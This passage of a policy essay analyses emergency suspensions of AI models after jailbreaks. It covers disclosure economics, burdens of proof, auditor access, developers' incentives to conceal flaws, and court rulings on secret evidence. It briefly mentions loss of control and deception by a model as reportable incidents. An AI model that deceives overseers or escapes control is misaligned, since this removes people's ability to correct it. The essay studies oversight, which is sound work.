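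| 30 days | The result of a three-week laboratory test, and whether a new classifier stops the original attack and close variations | What happened in a large incident, if records arrive late |
| 45 days | The main facts of a large incident | Why the model behaved that way |
| 90 days | Perhaps the cause, and how a retrained model performs | Whether attackers will find a different jailbreak |

A five-day order works best for an alarm that turns out to be trivial. Five days is enough to confirm that a jailbreak works, but failing to find one in that time should be treated as only weak evidence that none exists.

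Thirty days would cover most of the work on a single jailbreak. In June, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days. But 30 days may be too short for a large incident involving agents. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21. If the government had suspended the models that day, a 30-day order would have ended on August 20, six days before the outside report appeared. A 45-day order would have lasted until September 4, leaving nine days to use the report. Faster access for investigators could have helped as much as a longer order, since eight days passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the agreement to investigate.

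The model may change before a 90-day order ends. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5, so a test that finishes in the last week of the order might cover a version the developer has already replaced. Reviewers would then have to repeat at least the quicker tests on the new version.

A longer search for jailbreaks is more thorough, but no search can show that none exist. If a law let a model return only after the developer had proved its safeguards unbreakable, the suspension would never end. A workable condition would specify who must attack the safeguards, with what access and for how long, and would let the model return if the testers find no serious bypass that still works.

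## How unequal access to evidence affects the outcome

Repeating a jailbreak requires the original prompts, and finding out whether criminals have used it requires the developer's logs. The agency may not want to share the prompts, and the developer may not want to share its logs. The developer also controls the weights, its internal test results and any unreleased safeguards, while the government may have an intercepted message or a warning from another company. The legal deadline affects which side gains by withholding evidence.

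### What officials can infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller can't hide bad news by staying quiet (Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*). Their argument also applies to a suspended developer. Suppose the company in the water-plant example has searched its logs and found that customers used the jailbreak 0, 10, 20 or 30 times. Officials consider the four results equally likely. The company can withhold the logs but can't forge them, and it wants officials to believe the number is low.

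If companies stayed silent whatever they had found, officials would assume the average of 15 uses. A company with 0 or 10 uses would do better to show its logs. Once officials expect that, they would take silence to mean 20 or 30 uses, an average of 25, so a company with 20 would show its logs too. Only a company with 30 has nothing to gain from showing its logs, so officials can treat silence as an admission of 30.

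This doesn't work if disclosure itself harms the company. Usage logs contain customers' private conversations, and they may help someone sue the company later. Suppose disclosing them harms the company as much as officials believing there were 12 more uses. A company with 0 uses would still disclose its logs, because officials would otherwise estimate at least 15. A company with 10 wouldn't, because officials would estimate 20 if it stayed silent (the average of 10, 20 and 30), and disclosure would lower that estimate by only 10. Officials who receive no logs then can't tell whether the company had 10 uses or 30.

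Officials may also not know whether the evidence exists. Ronald Dye studied this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), where managers may or may not have learned something about their firm. Suppose disclosure is free again, but each company has only an even chance of having finished its search. Companies that found 0 or 10 uses say so, and those that found 20 or 30 pretend to be still searching. Of every eight companies, four really are still searching (average 15 uses) and two are hiding bad results (average 25). Officials who hear no result should therefore estimate about 18 uses. A company with 30 looks much better than it should, because officials can't distinguish it from companies that really haven't finished.

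The law could discourage slow searches by requiring a suspended developer to preserve its logs, start searching at once and certify when it has finished. Officials would then know when evidence existed, and could again draw conclusions from the developer's silence.

Even then, the inference is useful only if officials can act on it. In Grossman's model, the seller loses a sale when the buyer suspects the worst. But if a suspension order ends on day 45 regardless, the developer can leave officials' suspicions unanswered.

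### Who should have to prove what

Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997) explains why the burden of proof might fall on the side that can get evidence more cheaply. In their simplest case, the evidence would settle the question, and the side with the burden collects it only if it would win. An agency with the burden therefore pays for evidence only when the accusation is true, while a developer with the burden pays only when it is false.

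Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true, *c*<sub>A</sub> the agency's cost of proving it, and *c*<sub>D</sub> the developer's cost of disproving it. Putting the burden on the developer is cheaper overall if

(1 − *p*)*c*<sub>D</sub> < *p* × *c*<sub>A</sub>

A developer's cheaper access to evidence is a poor reason to make it disprove every unlikely accusation. Suppose there is a 40% chance that somebody has used the jailbreak. The developer could search its logs for $200,000, while the agency would spend $2 million because it would have to learn an unfamiliar system. If each side searches only when the evidence would support its case, the expected cost is $120,000 with the burden of proof on the developer and $800,000 with it on the agency. But if the chance of misuse were only 5%, the expected cost would be $190,000 with the burden on the developer and $100,000 with it on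 the agency, so the agency should bear it even though its search costs ten times as much.

The model also assumes that both sides could prove their case. A developer can show that a particular prompt doesn't appear in its logs, but it can't prove that its AI model is safe in general.

A legislature could address this unequal access by splitting the burden. The agency would have to justify the order as a whole, and the developer would have to produce evidence on the points that only it can easily check, such as past use, who has access and what a patch changes. The FRONTIER Act requires the agency to justify the order, but the July text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't require the developer to bring any evidence to the hearing.

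### Who gains from delay

The result of a delay depends on who causes it and on what happens to the order if the review isn't finished.

| | Developer delays | Agency delays |
|---|---|---|
| Order lapses | Developer gains: the model returns before anyone has read the logs | Developer gains: the model returns, whether or not it is dangerous |
| Order stands | Developer loses: it pays for its own delay | Agency gains: the model stays off and officials never have to prove their case |

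If the order lapses at a deadline, a developer with clean logs has little reason to stall, because showing them on day 3 could end the suspension early. Developers with damaging evidence in their logs benefit most from stalling, so the rule rewards the wrong companies. A developer also gains if the order lapses because the agency is late, but if its model is safe, it only gets back what it should have had. If the model is dangerous, people who depend on the water plant bear the risk whether the developer or the agency caused the delay.

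If the order stays in force, a developer that stalls mainly hurts itself, while a slow agency may also help rivals, who can sign up the developer's customers.

Tolling can combine the advantages of both rules by stopping the clock only for the developer's delays. Suppose the agency requests the logs on day 2 of a 45-day order, the developer has until day 12 to deliver them, and they arrive on day 22. The order would then end on day 55. An agency could abuse this by demanding a huge number of records on day 44, so a tolling rule should cover only specific requests made early, add one day for each day of delay, and limit the total extension. Someone outside the agency should also decide who caused the delay.

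Under an adverse inference, the reviewer assumes that the evidence a party withheld would have hurt that party. The review can then finish on time, and a safe model doesn't have to stay off while lawyers argue about the time limit. In the logs example, a reviewer who knew that the company had finished its search could take its silence to mean 30 uses, while a reviewer who didn't know should keep the estimate near 18. If officials have a laboratory result and refuse to report it, the reviewer should likewise assume that the model passed.

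Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from the other side. Reviewers likewise shouldn't presume that deleted conversations were incriminating if the developer routinely deletes them after 30 days to protect its customers' privacy. The presumption also can't replace evidence on a different question, because a reviewer can't infer from hidden logs whether the attack code works on a real plant.

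A regulator with the power to compel production can get the evidence itself. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section contains no such power, but its rules on independent verification organisations provide an indirect one. They apply to very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an extra assessment of such a developer at any time, then demand the unredacted report and its supporting material.

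However, the penalties are too small for an emergency. A developer that refuses a verification organisation access would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. In the earlier example on standards of proof, a suspension cost the developer and its customers at least $50 million a day. A developer that expected its logs to keep its model offline for months might choose to pay the fine. Refusing the Under Secretary's own request for documents isn't on the bill's list of violations that carry a fine, although the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance. Tolling or an adverse inference would deter such a developer more than the fine.

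### What outside auditors can see

If outsiders already had regular access to a developer's records, the two sides would have less to dispute during an emergency. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read the answers. Examining a model's weights and internal workings can reveal failures that prompting misses, and auditors also need documents about how the developer built and tested the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

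Developers still mostly decide how much evidence outsiders see. OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood Research read agents' transcripts after the Hugging Face attack, while Anthropic chose to release Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK's AI Security Institute a chance to test it first.

The FRONTIER Act would take much of this choice away from very large developers. A verification organisation could see unredacted materials and records, interview staff and examine systems, as far as its work reasonably required. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The developer would have more control over the separate auditor who checks each year whether it follows its own safety framework, because it could forbid that auditor to take notes or copy documents. The bill's access rule doesn't mention model weights,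 so a developer might dispute whether an assessment requires them. Inspection on the developer's premises would be an obvious compromise.

The organisation's report must also describe any material limit on its access. This helps with the problem Dye identified, because officials would learn that a developer had refused to show something, even if they didn't learn what.

An organisation that determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. As with Anthropic's draft bill, the clock starts only when the organisation makes this determination, so the deadline is a poor guide to how quickly a first suspicion would reach the government. Congress could require an early, unconfirmed warning for the most serious suspicions and let the full determination follow.

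The organisation has mixed incentives. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Because it is immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, losing the licence is its main worry, which should encourage it to report problems. But the developer chooses which licensed organisation to hire, so developers could still shop for a lenient evaluator.

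If the Secretary relied on a referral, the developer could read it at the hearing stage, instead of guessing at the case against it as Anthropic did in June.

### Whether developers would share less

The Atlantic Council recommends that review thresholds not depend on information that companies volunteer, because companies may stop sharing it. A simple calculation shows why this concern is reasonable.

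Suppose a developer finds a severe jailbreak in its own model, and a suspension would cost it $500 million. If it reports the jailbreak, there is a 30% chance of suspension, so reporting costs an expected $150 million. If it stays quiet, there is a 10% chance that somebody else will reveal the problem, in which case the government will certainly suspend the model, so silence costs an expected $50 million. A fine for concealment would have to exceed $1 billion to make silence more expensive than reporting.

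It may be easier to change the other numbers. If auditors or outside researchers would reveal the jailbreak 35% of the time, silence would cost $175 million and reporting would be cheaper even without a fine. Reporting would also be cheaper if officials suspended fewer than 10% of the developers that report promptly and have a workable fix. The calculation leaves out lawsuits and the damage from an actual attack, which give developers further reasons to report.

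The FRONTIER Act makes developers report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but an unused jailbreak probably doesn't count as one. The definition covers stolen weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and some kinds of deception by a model. A developer that found the water-plant jailbreak before anyone used it could probably legally keep it from officials. The Atlantic Council's objection is therefore strongest where officials most need a warning, because they would depend on the developer to volunteer it.

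In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential national system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. An AI law could similarly waive fines for prompt reports. It couldn't guarantee that a dangerous model would stay running, but it could give a developer who reports a problem a few days to fix it before any suspension, if nobody appeared to be exploiting it.

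### Rivals and investors as informants

Outsiders have their own reasons to speak or stay quiet. An investor loses money if the government suspends the developer's model, so officials can take its warning seriously, as they did with Amazon's in June. The same investor might keep a smaller problem to itself, so its silence doesn't show that the model is safe. A rival gains customers from a suspension and has a reason to exaggerate, but it also has the skill and the motive to find flaws that nobody else would look for.

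Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that a decision-maker can learn the truth from biased parties if their interests are opposed and it can check what they present. A rival will present evidence that a model is dangerous, and the developer will present evidence that it is safe. An official should therefore ask the rival for testable prompts and outputs, and ignore its opinion of how dangerous the model is. The rival should also have to disclose how many attempts it made, because three successes in ten attempts indicate a much more frequent problem than three in ten thousand.

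The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for frontier developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a frontier developer but could choose whether to review those from the public. The wording does not limit developers to reporting on their own models, so a rival's complaint could be guaranteed a review while an independent researcher's went unread. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports and legal protection for outside researchers. A version of these measures for jailbreaks would fill part of the gap.

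An informant's report might not stay confidential, since the developer can see everything the Secretary relied on. Congress could let the Secretary remove the informant's name but require disclosure of any financial interest the informant has. In a small industry, the developer might still guess the informant's identity.

### What American officials must show

A developer also has to know what the government thinks it did. The leading American case is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (D.C. Circuit, 2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four companies with wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the U.S. Navy used for training. After a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, and nobody showed Ralls the evidence. The court held that Ralls was entitled to notice, to the unclassified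 evidence behind the decision and to a chance to rebut it, but not to the classified evidence.

The same court applied this approach in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. The Defense Department had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies, which barred it from some government contracts. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote that the department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision. Officials can postpone these steps if they show a specific need, but a general appeal to national security isn't enough.

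The department argued that advance notice would help companies hide their ties to foreign governments. Garcia wasn't persuaded, partly because Hesai had been on the list before and already knew the department was interested in it. Anthropic also knew of the government's interest on June 12, because officials had spent the afternoon asking it to withdraw Fable 5. Officials could have argued that an attacker might use the bypass that evening. That would justify acting before Anthropic could respond, but it wouldn't explain why they withheld unclassified prompts or test results from the company once the model was off.

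American courts are much more tolerant of secrecy when the evidence is classified. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit let the government revoke the American pilot certificates of two Saudi men on evidence they never saw. The men had been able to respond in writing, and the judges had read the classified record. In a 2010 terrorism case, the same court noted that it had never decided whether an order could depend critically on evidence the affected party couldn't see. In the cases until then, the unclassified evidence had been enough.

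In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could use classified evidence against an Oregon charity, but should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. The charity still lost on this point because the judges thought the mistake had made no difference.

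### The rulings on Anthropic's supply-chain label

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has tested these rules on an AI developer. In March 2026 the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each label in a different court.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the first case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in Anthropic's favour on August 27. The department's whole explanation was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The department mainly feared that Anthropic could disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic learned of this reasoning only after it sued.

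The fear was mistaken because the department tests each new model before using it, and Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. The government produced no evidence to the contrary and dropped the claim. Judge Rita Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if officials had told it about their concern first. She also found no urgency that justified skipping this step. A need for secrecy couldn't explain the failure to tell Anthropic either, because the government later filed the entire record publicly.

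This is the best evidence so far that officials should have to show a developer their reasons. The officials had made a basic mistake about how the technology worked, and the company could have pointed it out in one meeting. The June suspension may not have involved such a mistake, but Anthropic had no written evidence to check for one.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second label 2–1 on September 25. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given it a chance to contest the decision. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the statute behind this label was broader, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had formally determined that an urgent national security interest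 required immediate action.

"Promptly" might be too loose a standard for a short suspension. In its brief to the court, Anthropic (2026) said it received the department's notice on March 4 but the written determination only on March 19. A 14-day order that began with the notice would have ended before the determination arrived.

The government had dropped its claim about interference with running models in this case too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority still found enough risk because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the majority excused the missing steps because an earlier chance to respond wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Hesai's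 case, decided five weeks earlier. The government also argued there that a response would have made no difference, but Garcia refused to assume this when the company had never had a chance to respond.

The two approaches suit different disputes. Anthropic had openly refused the military's terms, so Hegseth already knew the fact that mattered most to him. A suspension over a jailbreak is more likely to depend on disputed test results. Hesai's case is the better guide for that kind of suspension, because officials can't know what the developer's own tests would show until they ask.

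The appeals court refused in April to pause the label during the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges expedited the case, but their September ruling still came almost seven months after the notice. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing and that the government opposed the request on November 18. Both of the FRONTIER Act's orders would have expired well before the September ruling, so a developer can't count on a court to get it the evidence in time.

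### The European minimum

European law sets minimum protections even when the evidence is secret. *Kadi II* (2013) concerned Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because the United Nations had listed him as an associate of Osama bin Laden. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the authorities must give the person their reasons and the evidence against him, unless security requires them to withhold some of it. Judges must then check that at least one reason sufficient to justify the freeze has a solid factual basis. If the authorities won't show the evidence even to the judges, the judges must decide without it. Kadi won because none of the accusations had enough support.

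The other case, *ZZ*, came from the United Kingdom a few weeks earlier. Officials had barred a man with French and Algerian citizenship from the country on national security grounds, and a special tribunal had heard much of the case in secret. The Court of Justice accepted that officials could withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger security, but held that they must always tell the person the essence of the grounds.

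The distinction between grounds and evidence would have been useful in June. If the real worry was Chinese access to Mythos, officials could have said so in one sentence without revealing how they knew, and Anthropic would then have had reason to check its accounts as well as its classifiers.

### Showing secret evidence to somebody

An unclassified summary of the evidence is the quickest way to give a developer something to respond to. In June, a summary might have covered the type of attack, whether officials thought anyone had used it, and what would end the suspension. Just Security called for the Commerce Department to publish much the same information. But a summary can be too vague to answer or omit facts that help the developer, and only someone who has seen the original evidence can tell.

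A lawyer with a security clearance can read the original evidence. In June, such a lawyer could have asked exactly what the NSA had confirmed and whether it had tried the same tasks on other models. But the lawyer usually can't repeat the secret parts to the client, which is a serious handicap when only the client's engineers understand the model. A cleared engineer would often be more useful. Clearances can take months, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon had approved Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. If that approval was still valid in June, officials may have been able to show the evidence to someone at the company that evening.

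The United Kingdom also uses special advocates, cleared lawyers who represent the excluded person's interests in secret hearings. They can question officials and argue for more disclosure, but after reading the secret material they generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission. The European Court of Human Rights warned in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) that special advocates do little good if the person knows too little to give them useful instructions. In June there was no hearing where a special advocate could have appeared. The FRONTIER Act would provide for a hearing, and an advocate with technical advisers could help a small developer that has no cleared staff.

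Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary with a reliable secret source would have to either reveal the source's information to the developer or defend the order with weaker evidence. A better rule would let the Secretary use classified evidence if the developer were told the essence of the accusation, a cleared representative could examine the original, and a judge could later read all of it. An order based entirely on secret evidence should probably last for less time, since nobody at the developer could fully test that evidence.

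Sharing evidence with the company can also help the agency. In the water-plant example, the intercepted message might include an account name or a payment detail. If a cleared engineer at the company could search for it, the ten-day log review might take an afternoon, and officials would know in the first week whether the criminal group had used the jailbreak.
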